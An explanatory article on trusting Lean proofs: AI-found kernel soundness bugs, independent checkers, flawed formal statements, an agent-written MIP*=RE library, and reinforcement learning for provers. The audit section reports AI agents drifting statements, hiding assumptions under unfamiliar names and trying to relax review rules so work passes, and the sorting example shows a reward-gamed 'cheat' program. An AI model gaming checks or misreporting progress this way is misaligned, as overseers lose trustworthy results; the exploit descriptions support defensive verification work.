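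De Moura concludes that independent checking still works, since the proof needed two distinct bugs, but that users must keep both checkers up to date. This protection is limited because an author who knows a bug in each kernel can deliberately combine them, whereas two kernels failing at random would almost never fail on the same proof. With a second kernel, a false theorem requires two bugs that work together instead of one. Using lean4lean as the second kernel would not have added even this protection, because its code for inductive types is a port of the official kernel's code and had the same bug. Lean (2026) also warns in the release notes for version 4.32.2 that the exploit worked through Comparator.

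### Other kernel bugs found with AI

Three days before Kumar published his proof, Lean 4.32.1 fixed a bug that Patrick Hulin had found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. The bug let a malicious metaprogram get a proof of `False` past the kernel, but only from inside the same running process. According to Lean's release notes, a metaprogram in that position already had more direct ways to cheat. The bug did not affect Comparator. The release notes for version 4.33.0, published on 10 August, list five soundness fixes, including those for the bugs that Hulin and Kumar found. Two of the five bugs, including Kumar's, also affected Comparator users.

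Daniel Selsam of OpenAI then reported three more ways to prove `False`, which he had found with the company's internal models. Lean 4.33.1, released on 21 August, included fixes, and the September release notes for version 4.34.0 describe all three.

One bug came from a shortcut in how the kernel tests whether two expressions are equal by the rules of computation, which it does constantly. The test can miss a true equality, though it never reports a false one. To save time, the kernel grouped expressions it had already found equal. If it had found A equal to B and B equal to C, it treated A and C as equal, even where the test alone would have missed this. A and C really were equal, but the result now depended on which comparisons the kernel had made earlier. A crafted definition exploited this dependence to make the kernel generate a computation rule that didn't match the rule's stated type.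 An OpenAI agent produced two exploits from this bug, and Nanoda caught both.

Another bug involved extracting data from proofs. Lean treats any two proofs of the same proposition as equal, so if data could be extracted from them, two proofs containing different numbers would make those numbers equal. The kernel has a check to prevent this, but when it could not determine whether an expression was a proposition, it treated it as though it wasn't and skipped the check. Nanoda also accepted the bogus proof. Lean's developers believe that lean4lean does not have the bug.

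The remaining route went through Lean's runtime, which counts the references to each object so that it can free the object once nothing uses it. The counter had 32 bits and wrapped around if there were enough references. On a machine with at least 18 gigabytes of free memory, an attacker could make the runtime free memory that the kernel was still using, and turn the resulting corruption into a proof of `False`. Kernels that don't use Lean's runtime were safe. Version 4.33.1 also requires a newer GMP, because older versions of that library, including one shipped with Lean's portable Linux releases, contain bugs that can give unsound results in rare cases.

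All three of Selsam's routes need a deliberately constructed input. The developers say the bugs matter for proofs from untrusted sources, not for a project that only compiles its own code. The theorems in Mathlib are therefore not in doubt because of these bugs, but the bugs are a reason to put less weight on the kernel's earlier record. Broekhoff (2025) quotes Carneiro as saying that nobody had reported a soundness bug in the Lean 3 kernel in its whole release history, but few people had a motive to attack that kernel, and they did not have models that could search for weaknesses. Other systems have also had soundness bugs, and Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?*, a blog post about the Collatz case, mentions Isabelle among many others.

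On the strict measure, each affected version of Lean's kernel has a soundness error of 1, like the small language models in OpenAI's experiment. But the kernel was harder to fool. A strong model or a specialist had to find an obscure feature of its internals to exploit, and after each fix the same trick no longer works for anyone.

### Independent kernels and inert exports

Checking is safer when it is separate from the author's code. Someone compiles the file in a sandbox and exports the result as a plain list of definitions, statements and proof terms, with nothing for the checker to run. A kernel then checks this list in a new process that no metaprogram has touched. This stops attacks like the one Hulin found, which depend on running inside the kernel's process. It doesn't catch the Collatz bug, because the faulty definition is part of the export. To catch it, the reader needs a second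 kernel with different code.

A second kernel has become much easier to find. In February, Breitner (2026) listed five separate checkers on the Lean Kernel Arena, a public test site, and described three as serious and complete. A later round, which included Lean 4.35.0, had 36 entries, written in languages including Rust, Haskell, COBOL and the typesetting language TeX. The site tests every entry on 97 invalid proofs and 150 valid ones. Of the 36 entries, 27 accepted none of the invalid proofs, although some declined to judge a few. The official kernel and Nanoda rejected all 97.

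Each of the other nine accepted at least one invalid proof. One accepted two, although Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "vow-lean-kernel"* describes it as "sound-by-construction on what it accepts". Even a perfect score is limited evidence, since a test suite can cover only mistakes somebody has thought of.

The 36 entries are also not all independent. According to Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "lean4lean"*, lean4lean derives directly from the official C++ kernel and probably shares some of its bugs. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "sonanoda"* describes an experimental kernel that began as a copy of Nanoda. Even separately written programs can share a mistake. Nanoda and the official kernel both failed to keep data out of proofs.

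The best second check comes from a kernel that does the critical step differently. Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "rec-missing-ih"* shows this with the bug in the equality shortcut. The official kernel re-derived the same broken rule each time it reread the export, so rechecking with it was useless. Kernels that independently constructed the rule rejected the file.

Running several kernels takes little processor time. The Arena reports that checking all of Mathlib takes about 34 minutes of processor time with the official kernel, 16 with Nanoda and just over one with the fastest entry. Mathlib is far larger than most individual proofs, so anyone who receives an important proof from an untrusted model has time to check it with three or four kernels of different design.

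### Checkers with their own soundness proofs

Tests alone can't show that a checker is sound. Kang and Kim (2026) explain why in *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁*, in terms of computer security. A single successful attack proves that a program is unsafe, but the claim that no attack exists covers infinitely many inputs, so only a proof can establish it. A proof checker is also a program, and the claim that it is sound covers infinitely many inputs too.

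lean4lean is the best-documented attempt at such a proof. Carneiro (2024), in *Lean4Lean*, presented it as the first complete checker for Lean 4 apart from the official one. He wrote it in Lean so that people could use Lean to prove theorems about it. It can check all of Mathlib and runs 20 to 50 per cent slower than the official kernel. Carneiro has also formalised Lean's type theory, proved some theorems about it, and used them to prove parts of the checker correct.

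This doesn't prove that lean4lean as a whole never accepts an invalid proof. For example, lean4lean had inherited the Collatz bug along with the official kernel's treatment of inductive types, so no valid correctness proof can have covered the faulty code. lean4lean also wrongly rejects seven of the Arena's valid inputs, including a large one on the Navier–Stokes and Euler equations. This incompleteness can't let a false theorem through, but it means that lean4lean can't yet provide a second check on every proof.

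Press accounts disagree about how much anyone has proved about two other checkers, con-leche (in Lean) and con-ron (in Rust). The Arena's results can't settle the matter. Each checker rejected 94 of the 97 invalid proofs and declined the other three, and each accepted 144 of the 150 valid ones and declined the other six. These are good test scores, and declining is the safe response to an unfamiliar input, but they don't prove either checker correct. The Arena also uses a 669-megabyte Lean development named con-leche as one of its valid inputs. Its size suggests that there is serious formal work behind that checker, but doesn't show which property the work establishes.

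A claim that a checker "has a soundness proof" can mean several things. The theorem might be that the program follows Lean's typing rules, that the rules are consistent, or both. It might cover the whole program or only some functions. If the theorem is about a Lean program and users run a Rust version, someone also has to show that the two behave alike. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, Lean can't prove its own logic consistent unless that logic is inconsistent. A soundness proof in Lean can therefore show only that the program follows the rules, unless it assumes something stronger than Lean's logic.

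### Compiler, hardware and logic

A compiler turns a verified checker's source code into machine code, and a bug in the compiler could introduce errors that the proof ruled out. Using kernels written in several languages reduces this risk, because they would all accept a false theorem only if several unrelated compilers had bugs that caused it. One Arena entry, con-agua, uses x86-64 assembly, which is close to the processor's own instructions and needs no ordinary compiler. Running the check again on a different computer gives good protection against random hardware faults, which are unlikely to affect two machines in the same way.

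Checking a proof with more kernels doesn't protect against an inconsistent logic, because the kernels all implement the same rules. In an inconsistent system every statement has a proof, and even a perfect kernel would accept all of those proofs. Kang and Kim define assurance only relative to a consistent formal system fixed in advance.

Work by Benjamin Werner and Carneiro ties the consistency of Lean's logic to that of ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, extended with axioms asserting that certain very large infinite sets, called inaccessible cardinals, exist. Lean's type theory is consistent if and only if this extended set theory is. Set theorists have worked with inaccessible cardinals for decades without finding a contradiction, which is strong evidence that Lean's logic is consistent, but not a proof. Anyone who accepts a Lean theorem relies on that evidence.

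## Whether the formal statement says what was meant

Even if the logic is consistent and the kernel has no bugs, an accepted proof can still prove the wrong theorem. Faithfulness also depends on what somebody meant by the statement, which isn't part of the kernel's input, so a better kernel can't detect a mismatch. *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026), a blog post by the company noze, calls the result of a bad translation "a theorem that is true and off target".

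A mismatch is harmless to a proof if the formal statement implies the intended claim, because proving the first also proves the second. The American Institute of Mathematics has a Lean version of the conjecture that the nontrivial zeros of the Riemann zeta function are simple, meaning that the function's derivative is not zero there. The Lean version covers all the zeros, so proving it would prove the conjecture. According to a comment, the proof for the trivial zeros is classical. If the formal statement is weaker than the claim, it can have a valid proof while the claim remains open. For disproofs the directions are reversed, so refuting a formal statement that is too strong may leave the claim open.

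### A sorting program that returns nothing

Suppose someone asks a model for a program that sorts lists of whole numbers, together with a proof that it works. The person writes this specification:

```lean
def Ordered (l : List Nat) : Prop := l.Pairwise (· ≤ ·)

def SortSpec (f : List Nat → List Nat) : Prop :=
  ∀ l, Ordered (f l)
```

The first definition calls a list ordered if each entry is at most as large as every later entry. The second requires a program `f` to return an ordered list for every input `l`. The model can answer with a program that ignores its input and always returns the empty list:

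```lean
def cheat (_ : List Nat) : List Nat := []

theorem cheat_ok : SortSpec cheat :=
  fun _ => List.Pairwise.nil
```

If the specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in order, a program that always returns the empty list satisfies it. The empty list has no entries out of order, so the proof is valid and the kernel accepts it, but a user who runs the program on [3, 1, 2] gets back an empty list. Training that rewards a model for accepted proofs would favour this program over a real sorting algorithm, because it is much easier to verify.

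The specification lacks a condition that connects the output to the input:

```lean
def SortSpec' (f : List Nat → List Nat) : Prop :=
  ∀ l, Ordered (f l) ∧ (f l).Perm l
```

`Perm` means that one list is a rearrangement of the other, with the same number of copies of each entry. The empty list is not a rearrangement of [3, 1, 2], so `cheat` does not meet the new specification. Every list of numbers has exactly one ordered rearrangement, so any two programs that meet the specification return the same output for every input. The proof is also harder, because for insertion sort, which puts the numbers one by one into an ordered list, it has to show that each insertion keeps the list in order and adds exactly one copy of the new number.

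Other plausible repairs are too weak. If the output only has to be as long as the input, a program can return a list of zeros. If it only has to contain the same numbers, a program can drop duplicates and turn [2, 2, 1] into [1, 2]. Both conditions together still let a program turn [1, 1, 2] into [1, 2, 2]. The permutation condition rules these out, but it doesn't limit how long the program takes. It also doesn't determine the order of records that have the same value in the field being sorted. If a shop sorts its customers by age and wants customers of the same age to stay in their original order, it needs a further condition.

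### Ways a statement can go wrong

The first sorting specification fails because its conclusion is too weak. Errors in the hypotheses can be harder to see. The next statement is about a sequence f that falls at every step:

```lean
theorem falls (f : Nat → Nat)
    (h : ∀ n, f (n + 1) < f n) : f 7 = 1000
```

This theorem has a valid proof, but so would any other conclusion about f, because no sequence satisfies the hypothesis. The author may have had integers in mind, which can decrease forever, but `Nat` contains only 0, 1, 2 and so on. A sequence that starts at f 0 can decrease at most f 0 times before it reaches zero.

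An author can also place the conclusion among the assumptions. Goldbach's conjecture, which is open, holds that every even number from 4 upwards is the sum of two primes. This code appears to prove it:

```lean
structure EvenCase (n : Nat) : Prop where
  large : 2 ≤ n
  split : ∃ p q : Nat, p.Prime ∧ q.Prime ∧ p + q = 2 * n

theorem goldbach (n : Nat) (h : EvenCase n) :
    ∃ p q : Nat, p.Prime ∧ q.Prime ∧ p + q = 2 * n :=
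  h.split
```

Anyone who wants to use the theorem must first supply an `EvenCase n`, which already contains the two primes that the proof returns. `#print axioms` does not reveal this, because it lists axioms and not a theorem's ordinary hypotheses.

Definitions can make a theorem empty too. The formula for the sum of the numbers from 1 to n normally takes a short induction. Here it takes none:

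```lean
def sumTo (n : Nat) : Nat := n * (n + 1) / 2

theorem gauss (n : Nat) : sumTo n = n * (n + 1) / 2 := rfl
```

`rfl` proves that a thing equals itself. The author defined `sumTo` as the formula instead of as a sum, so the theorem involves no addition of the numbers from 1 to n.

A further source of errors is Lean's own conventions. A function in Lean has to return a value for every input of its type, and Mathlib sets any number divided by zero to zero. The following theorem is false in ordinary mathematics and true in Lean:

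```lean
theorem reciprocal_zero : ∃ x : ℚ, 1 / x = 0 :=
  ⟨0, div_zero 1⟩
```

Subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero in the same way, so 3 - 5 is 0. These conventions make many proofs shorter and do no harm when the statement excludes the special case, for example with the hypothesis x ≠ 0. An author who forgets the exclusion may prove a theorem that holds only because of the convention.

A formal statement's name doesn't guarantee that the statement says what was meant. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* warns that anyone can write a complicated statement and call it `TheRiemannHypothesis`. It also points out that defining and naming the statement 2 + 2 = 5 is easy in Lean but does not prove it.

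### The audit of a theorem behind MIP\* = RE

Several of these errors occurred in a large project whose complete history is public. *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\*=RE* (Lu, Deng and colleagues, 2026) covers the low individual-degree test, one component of the proof of MIP\* = RE, a theorem about interactive proofs. MIP\* = RE implies that a verifier who questions two provers sharing quantum entanglement can check answers to problems as hard as the halting problem, which no computer can solve in general. In the low individual-degree test, a referee asks two provers, who cannot communicate, for values of a polynomial in m variables whose degree in each variable is at most d. The theorem about this test shows that if the provers pass with high probability, their answers approximately match measurements that each select a single polynomial.

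AI agents wrote all 126,367 lines of the Lean library in 63 days. People set the goals, decided what to do when the formalization disagreed with the published paper, and audited the final statements. At first the agents worked on separate tasks, and a task counted as finished when its target theorem compiled. This allowed what Lu and colleagues call statement drift, in which a formal statement or definition changes, leaving the intended claim unproved.

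| Defect | Entered | How it came to light | Repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| A graph operator was defined as the expression it was supposed to equal | 27 March | Review of a later change | 1 May |
| Some of the second prover's operators acted on the first prover's system | By 3 April | An audit | 4 April |
| A lemma about approximating a measurement used an unrelated one-dimensional space | 9 April | Later steps could not use the lemma | Statement on 9 April, proof on 3 May |
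| The main theorem assumed its own conclusion | 12 April | Maintainers flagged the hypothesis | Proof finished on 23 May |
| An optimisation step assumed an inequality that is false in general | 6 May | Work on the proof of that step | 19 May |

The main theorem of 12 April had the same form as the Goldbach example. One of its hypotheses already contained the measurements that the proof was supposed to construct, and the proof returned them without using the fact that the provers had passed the test. The first row of the table shows the same error as `sumTo`, in a harder subject.

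The number of `sorry` gaps was a poor guide to progress. On 29 April only the main theorem still had one, but 114 of the 283 declarations in the project's plan were not yet fully formalized. On 8 May the maintainers rejected a change that would have removed the last `sorry` by adding two unproved hypotheses to the main theorem. One of the original paper's authors then spent two days comparing nine Lean statements with the published text, starting from the main theorem. From 11 May, agents had to restore the paper's statement even if this reopened a gap. The count peaked at ten during the repairs and reached zero on 23 May.

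Lu and colleagues added automatic checks as they learned which errors recurred. They introduced an axiom audit on 16 April, a day after a reviewer found a theorem that depended on `sorry`. One scanner flagged names associated with unproved assumptions, and another flagged hypotheses that repeat a theorem's conclusion. When run on old snapshots, the final version of the first scanner flagged 63 declarations in the snapshot from 6 May and none in those from 11 May to 5 June. This is weak evidence that the problem had gone, since an agent can hide an assumption under an unfamiliar name, and Lu and colleagues report that agents kept finding new ways to satisfy the local checks. They therefore continued to have the mathematics reviewed. They also loaded the AI reviewers' instructions from a protected copy so that an agent could not relax the rules for its own submission.

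The published paper contained mistakes as well. Agents and reviewers filed 25 notes on suspected disagreements between it and the formalization. Nine involved no discrepancy, thirteen led to repairs of the formalization, and three led to corrected theorem statements. One correction concerned a sampling parameter k, which the paper required to be at least md. This permits k = 0 when the degree d is 0. The error bound is a multiple of k², so it would then be zero, and the printed theorem would require perfect agreement even from provers who might sometimes fail the test. The Lean theorem requires k to be positive and at least 400md. People had to approve this change, which departs from the printed text to state a true version of the intended theorem.

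These defects were found in different ways. If a statement is too strong, as the printed theorem was, somebody eventually gets stuck trying to prove it. A statement that is too weak is easier to prove, and the defect shows only when a later step needs more than the statement provides. A project's final theorem has no later step, so people have to judge it by reading it. Here the final theorem was tested later, because Thomas Vidick has since completed a Lean proof of the whole of MIP\* = RE on top of the library.

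Lu and colleagues also sorted 21,651 review comments and reports by subject. About 55 per cent concerned the mathematics or its agreement with the paper, while 12 per cent concerned the build and audit machinery. These shares are approximate because a language model did the first reading, and they describe a single project. They still indicate where reviewers spend their effort once a kernel checks the proofs.

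### What readers received with Astra's ten results

Most readers of a formal proof see only the finished product, not its history. On 1 August 2026, OpenAI published ten results on problems where there had been no progress on the main result for at least a decade. *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* credits the arguments to an internal version of OpenAI's model Astra. People used the same model to turn the arguments into manuscripts, and the model then formalized each one in Lean. OpenAI takes responsibility for the correctness of the manuscripts and the formal proofs.

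The manuscripts run to 249 pages. According to noze, the accompanying repository has an index of twelve main theorems that lists each one's Lean name, its file and the axioms it uses. The main files contain no `sorry`, no added axioms and no `native_decide`. A separate directory contains statements against which Comparator can check the proofs. A reader who wants to know what the kernel has verified can therefore start with twelve statements rather than the 249 pages.

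Quartz (2026) reported that the absence of `sorry` indicated that every step was verified. This reasonably describes the steps, but it does not establish whether the twelve statements match the problems in the titles. The index lists the review status as "agent-reviewed", and noze concludes that peer review had not begun. On the day of release, the evidence that the statements matched the problems was what OpenAI and its agents reported, along with whatever readers could check themselves.

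How much a reader can confirm depends on the problem. One result concerns the smallest number of points for which every colouring of the connecting lines with k colours contains a triangle of a single colour. A reader who knows some Lean can compare that description with a few lines of code. Another result is that a non-sofic group exists. Roughly, a group is sofic if permutations of finite sets can approximate any finite part of it as closely as one likes. If the Lean definition required an exact match instead, groups that mathematicians have known for decades would fail it, and the theorem would be true but uninteresting. A reader needs some training in group theory to understand the definition well enough to notice such a mistake.

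### Axiom's proof from three outside theorems

Mathematics papers usually cite earlier theorems without proving them again. A formal proof can do the same by declaring those theorems as axioms, which makes its certificate conditional on them. Axiom Math's *The Extended Riemann Hypothesis for Dedekind zeta functions of totally real fields* (2026) is a large example, from the company that built the AXLE checker. It extends the method behind the Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis to number fields, which are number systems made by adding roots of polynomials to the fractions. Each number field has its own zeta function, named after Richard Dedekind. The paper's main theorem is that this function has no zeros with real part above 1/2 if the field is totally real, meaning that it can be placed inside the complex numbers only as a set of real numbers.

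The proof uses three results from the literature. One is an averaged version of a formula of Colmez, and the other two are theorems on the Brumer–Stark conjecture. Axiom formalized only the deduction from these results to the main theorems. Reduced to a sketch, the Lean code has this form:

```lean
axiom outside : P

theorem main : Q := deduction outside
```

The kernel has verified that the new theorem (Q) follows from the three cited results (P). P could have been stated as a hypothesis of the theorem instead of as an axiom, but an axiom is more visible because `#print axioms` lists it. Under the Lean community's guidelines, any axiom beyond the standard three indicates an incomplete proof. That description is fair here, but it would also apply to a conventional paper that cites the same theorems.

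An outside axiom can fail in two ways. The published theorem may be wrong, which is a risk whenever one paper cites another. The Lean version may also be stronger than the published theorem, and the new result may then depend on the extra part, which could be false. A reader therefore has to check that the final theorem is at least as strong as the company's claim and that the axioms are no stronger than the published theorems.

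Inc. Russia puts the code for the extended hypothesis at about 1.33 million lines and the number of theorems at seven. Root.cz reports that an independent check on 30 November, a day after the announcement, confirmed that the code compiles and uses exactly the three declared axioms. Nobody had yet confirmed that the axioms match the cited theorems, which requires specialists in several areas of number theory.

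Axiom had divided the work this way in an earlier project on the distribution of certain primes, where it asked its prover for the new analytic argument and left deep theorems by Ribet and Leopoldt unproved.

### How people check a statement

The most direct remedy is for an expert to read the statement and every definition it uses. If a theorem's statement is not already in Mathlib, the Lean community requires an expert to confirm it as part of verification. For the MIP\* = RE component, an author of the original paper and the project team traced the definitions down to Lean's basic notions. The team also exported the theorem and its definitions to a single file that depends only on Mathlib, so that outsiders don't have to search through the library. Comparator checks that the proof establishes the theorem as stated in that file. Experts can still make mistakes, as they did in the paper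 that included the condition allowing k = 0.

Back-translation takes less work. A model that has not seen the original claim turns the Lean statement into ordinary language, and a person compares the result with the claim. For the first sorting specification, a good back-translation would be "for every input, the program returns an ordered list", and many readers would notice that nothing ties the output to the input. The method is less useful for `falls`, because an accurate translation would mention a sequence of natural numbers that falls at every step, and a reader could easily miss that no such sequence exists. The model may also go by a suggestive name instead of its definition, and describe `sumTo` as a sum. Replacing the names with neutral ones before translation reduces this risk.

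An author can also test a statement by proving consequences it should have. For a specification, the author can show that a known wrong program fails it and a known right one meets it. For a theorem with hypotheses, the author can give an example that satisfies them all, which is impossible for `falls`. For a definition, the author can prove familiar facts about it. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, added the Riemann zeta function and its relatives to Mathlib, along with a formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis. They also proved Dirichlet's theorem on primes in arithmetic progressions, a classical result about the same functions, and a badly wrong definition would probably have blocked that proof. These tests can miss defects that are visible only in the definition. `sumTo`, for example, returns the right value for every n, so no numerical example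 exposes its defect.

These tests matter most when a statement has no proof yet. Reservoir's *Formal Conjectures* describes a collection of open conjectures stated in Lean and warns that the statements may contain subtle inaccuracies. The project relies on careful human review. Proof attempts helped protect the MIP\* = RE project from such errors, but a conjecture whose formal statement is slightly too strong may stand for years before anyone tries hard enough to prove it and fails.

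The best protection, when available, is a reference definition that others have already examined. Mathlib's maintainers have checked its statements of several famous theorems and conjectures, including the Riemann hypothesis. When a Lean proof of that hypothesis appeared in November 2026, the mathematician James Maynard advised some care in making sure that a Lean verification proves the intended thing, according to a news report reposted in Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that two independent tools confirmed that the theorem matched Mathlib's statement. Mathlib's statement predated the proof and came from people with no stake in the proof, so the proof's author could not have adjusted the statement to make the proof easier. Lean's public benchmark for AI formalization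 applies the same idea by giving preference to problems that need at most about a page of definitions beyond Mathlib's.

### When the statement is easier to judge than the proof

With a formal proof, the reader has to judge the statement rather than the proof, and can still get this wrong. The reader gains if the statement is much easier to judge. For sorting, the reader checks two short conditions instead of the program, however complicated the algorithm is. For Axiom's release, the reader checks seven theorems and three axioms, along with the definitions behind them, which is far less than the full 1.33 million lines.

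Length is only a rough guide to difficulty. The statement about non-sofic groups is short, but a reader who can't follow the definition still has to rely on an expert, just as they would with a proof they couldn't follow. Checking the statement is less work than refereeing the proof, and nobody has to repeat it for a second proof of the same statement. A reviewed definition in Mathlib therefore becomes more useful with each theorem that relies on it, while a new definition written for a single result needs its own review.

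Reading a specification instead of the code helps less as the specification approaches the length of the program. If a program has to follow hundreds of special rules, its specification must contain them too, and a reader can overlook a missing rule in the specification as easily as in the code. Writing the rules twice may expose some mistakes, because the proof fails wherever the two versions disagree. But if a model writes both versions from the same misunderstanding, they will agree, and the kernel will accept the proof.

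## Training models to write Lean proofs

Once a formal statement expresses what its author meant, someone still has to find a proof. Language models can learn to do this because Lean can mark their attempts automatically. The training loop has four steps:

1. The model receives a formal statement without a proof.
2. It writes one or more attempts.
3. Lean accepts or rejects each attempt.
4. The training program uses the verdicts to adjust the model's weights, and the loop starts again with other statements.

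Unlike Kirchner and colleagues' checkability training, this loop needs no answer key, because Lean can check new proofs. The check in the third step also has to reject files that compile without proving the theorem, or the model may learn to write them.

Some models write a complete proof before Lean checks any of it. Others propose one tactic at a time, and Lean runs each one and returns the remaining goals. Kripner and Straka (2026), in *NanoProof*, point out that a model writing the whole proof has to work out for itself how each tactic changes the goal. A step-by-step prover sees the actual goals and can go back to an earlier step and try a different tactic.

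### Expert iteration and reinforcement learning

Expert iteration trains a model on its own proofs that Lean has accepted, using ordinary next-token prediction. The model then attempts the statements again and proves some that it couldn't prove before. In 2022, OpenAI ran eight rounds of this with a prover for an earlier version of Lean. The prover solved 41.2 per cent of miniF2F, a collection of problems mostly from high-school competitions. The previous best score was 29.3 per cent.

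Reinforcement learning also uses the rejected attempts. It makes an attempt more or less probable according to a numerical reward, which is usually 1 if Lean accepts the proof and 0 if it doesn't. A common version is GRPO, short for group relative policy optimisation. The model writes a group of attempts at the same statement, and each attempt gets a score called its advantage:

```
advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation
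```

Suppose the model makes eight attempts and Lean accepts two. The mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25, and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.43. Each accepted proof has an advantage of 0.75/0.43, or about +1.73, and each rejected one has an advantage of −0.25/0.43, or about −0.58. The eight advantages add up to zero.

Every token of an attempt receives that attempt's advantage A. Let ρ be the token's probability under the updated model divided by its probability under the model that wrote the attempt. Training tries to increase the average over all tokens of

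```
min(ρ × A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A)
```

where `clip` keeps ρ between the two limits. At the start ρ is 1, so the first step raises the probability of every token in the two accepted proofs and lowers it in the other six, with three times as much force per token on the accepted ones. If ε is 0.2, the incentive stops once a token in an accepted proof has become 20 per cent more probable, or one in a rejected proof 20 per cent less probable. GRPO usually also subtracts a penalty for drifting too far from a reference model. Eight attempts are weak evidence about which tokens were good, and these limits stop the model from changing too much because of them.

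In expert iteration, the two accepted proofs would simply join the training data and the six failures would have no effect. GRPO also takes account of how hard the statement is for the model:

| Accepted attempts out of eight | Advantage of each accepted proof | Advantage of each rejected proof |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 6 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

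Rare successes affect training much more than routine ones. If all eight attempts fail, every reward equals the mean, and the model learns nothing from them.

### Learning from problems the model can't yet solve

Failed groups are common on hard problems because the model rarely earns a reward, which researchers call a sparse reward. If a model proves a statement once in every hundred attempts, all eight attempts in a group will fail about 92 per cent of the time.

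Programs that learned Go and chess played against themselves, so they always had an opponent of their own strength. OpenAI noted in 2022 that a prover has no such opponent, and that at each step it must choose from infinitely many tactics, some of which require a new mathematical expression. OpenAI sampled tactics from a language model and replaced the opponent with a curriculum, a set of unproved statements of varying difficulty that people had collected by hand. The prover learned from the easy statements first, which let it prove harder ones in later rounds.

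AlphaProof, a prover from Google DeepMind, trained on a far larger set of problems. In *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025) describe how a language model translated about a million problems from ordinary language into about 80 million formal statements. Translations of the same problem could differ in meaning, but they didn't have to be faithful because a mistranslated problem is still an exercise with a checkable answer. AlphaProof chose at random whether to try to prove or disprove each statement.

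A large collection will still contain many statements that are too easy or too hard. Kripner and Straka's program gives less weight to theorems that the prover has proved several times in a row and to those it has never proved. It also gives less weight to theorems with a one-tactic proof, because no shorter proof exists.

Another approach is to divide a proof into smaller goals. A proof by induction, for example, has a base case and an induction step, and a prover can search for each separately and spend more time on the harder one. AlphaProof's reward favors splitting a goal into parts of similar difficulty. Each tactic subtracts one point, but where a proof branches, only the longest branch counts. If the first tactic splits a goal into parts that need three and five further tactics, the total is −6. If the parts need four tactics each, the total is −5, although both proofs contain nine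 tactics.

Lean can also show where a failed proof went wrong. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (Kim and Yun, 2026) uses this to score each tactic separately. Every tactic in an accepted proof scores 1. In a rejected proof, the tactics before the first error score −0.05, and the faulty tactic and all later ones score −0.1. Kim and Yun subtract the group's mean reward from each tactic's score and add the result to the advantage of the tactic's first token, which usually names the tactic and so determines what follows.

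In the group with two accepted proofs out of eight, suppose one rejected proof has five tactics and fails at the third. The first tokens of its first two tactics receive −0.58 − 0.30 = −0.88, and those of the other three receive −0.58 − 0.35 = −0.93. Training still discourages the valid steps, but slightly less than the faulty ones. The method matters most when all eight attempts fail, because the ordinary advantages are then zero but the tactic scores still discourage the errors slightly more than the valid steps.

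The gains were modest. A model with 7 billion parameters, allowed 64 attempts per problem, improved from 56.7 to 59.2 per cent on miniF2F, about twice the gain from pass-or-fail rewards alone. On ProofNet, a set of undergraduate problems, its score with 64 attempts didn't improve. A second model gained 0.6 points on miniF2F. The effect was probably small because Lean can confirm that a tactic is valid but not that it brings the goal closer to a proof.

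AlphaProof has a further method for a single problem that resists ordinary search. It generates large numbers of variants of the problem, such as simpler or more general versions, and trains on them with the same reinforcement learning as before. Success on the easier variants provides the rewards that the original problem doesn't. Hubert and colleagues measured the effect on past problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) and the Putnam competition for undergraduates. The budgets are averages per problem, in running time on Google's TPU chips:

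| Budget per problem | IMO problems solved | Putnam problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| 2 TPU-minutes of search | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| 12 TPU-hours of search | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| 50 TPU-days of training on variants | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| 500 TPU-days of training on variants | 58.3% | 56.1% |

AlphaProof used 1,000 times as much compute in the last row as in the second and solved roughly 15 percentage points more of each set. The compute budgets don't include its main training, which took about 80,000 TPU-days.

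### The cost of asking Lean

Checking a single proof is usually quick, but training requires a very large number of checks. *Learning Lean Feedback for Efficient Proof-Candidate Evaluation on GPUs* (Milikic, Bamas and colleagues, 2026) reports timings from the training of a prover with 8 billion parameters. In each step, the prover made eight attempts at each of 128 problems. Sixty-four copies of Lean checked the 1,024 attempts in about 420 seconds, or 40 per cent of the step's total time. The graphics processors that run the model were mostly idle during the checking.

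Each check had a limit of 60 seconds, and proofs that took longer earned no reward. When Milikic and colleagues rechecked 870 of the timed-out proofs with a limit of ten minutes, 797 checks finished, and 463 of those proofs were valid even though they had earned the model no reward.

They then trained language models to predict whether Lean would accept a proof. One model reads a proof and answers true or false. If it answers true, a second model copies out the proof and inserts the goals and error messages it predicts Lean would produce. The pair accepts a proof only if neither model finds a fault. The pair agreed with Lean on 87.8 per cent of 68,932 proofs from three public provers. On one graphics processor, it processed about four times as many proofs per second as the 64 copies of Lean.

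In the main experiment, Lean and the predictor ran on each batch at the same time. The predictor finished after 90 seconds on average, by which time Lean had checked about 43 per cent of the attempts. Training used Lean's results for those attempts and predictions for the rest. For comparison, Milikic and colleagues also trained with Lean alone and a limit of 13 seconds per proof, which took the same amount of time. They tested each prover on miniF2F with one attempt per problem and with 32, checking the proofs in Lean.

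| Source of rewards | Solved with 1 attempt | Solved with 32 attempts | Time per training step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 53.8% | 72.8% | – |
| Lean, 60-second limit | 62.4% | 71.3% | 1,050 s |
| Lean and predictor | 62.2% | 72.4% | 720 s |
| Lean, 13-second limit | 59.8% | 69.7% | 720 s |

The predictor shortened each training step by about 31 per cent and produced nearly the same prover. A second run gave similar results. The benefit depends on the hardware, and Milikic and colleagues expect it to shrink for laboratories that can afford many more processors to run Lean.

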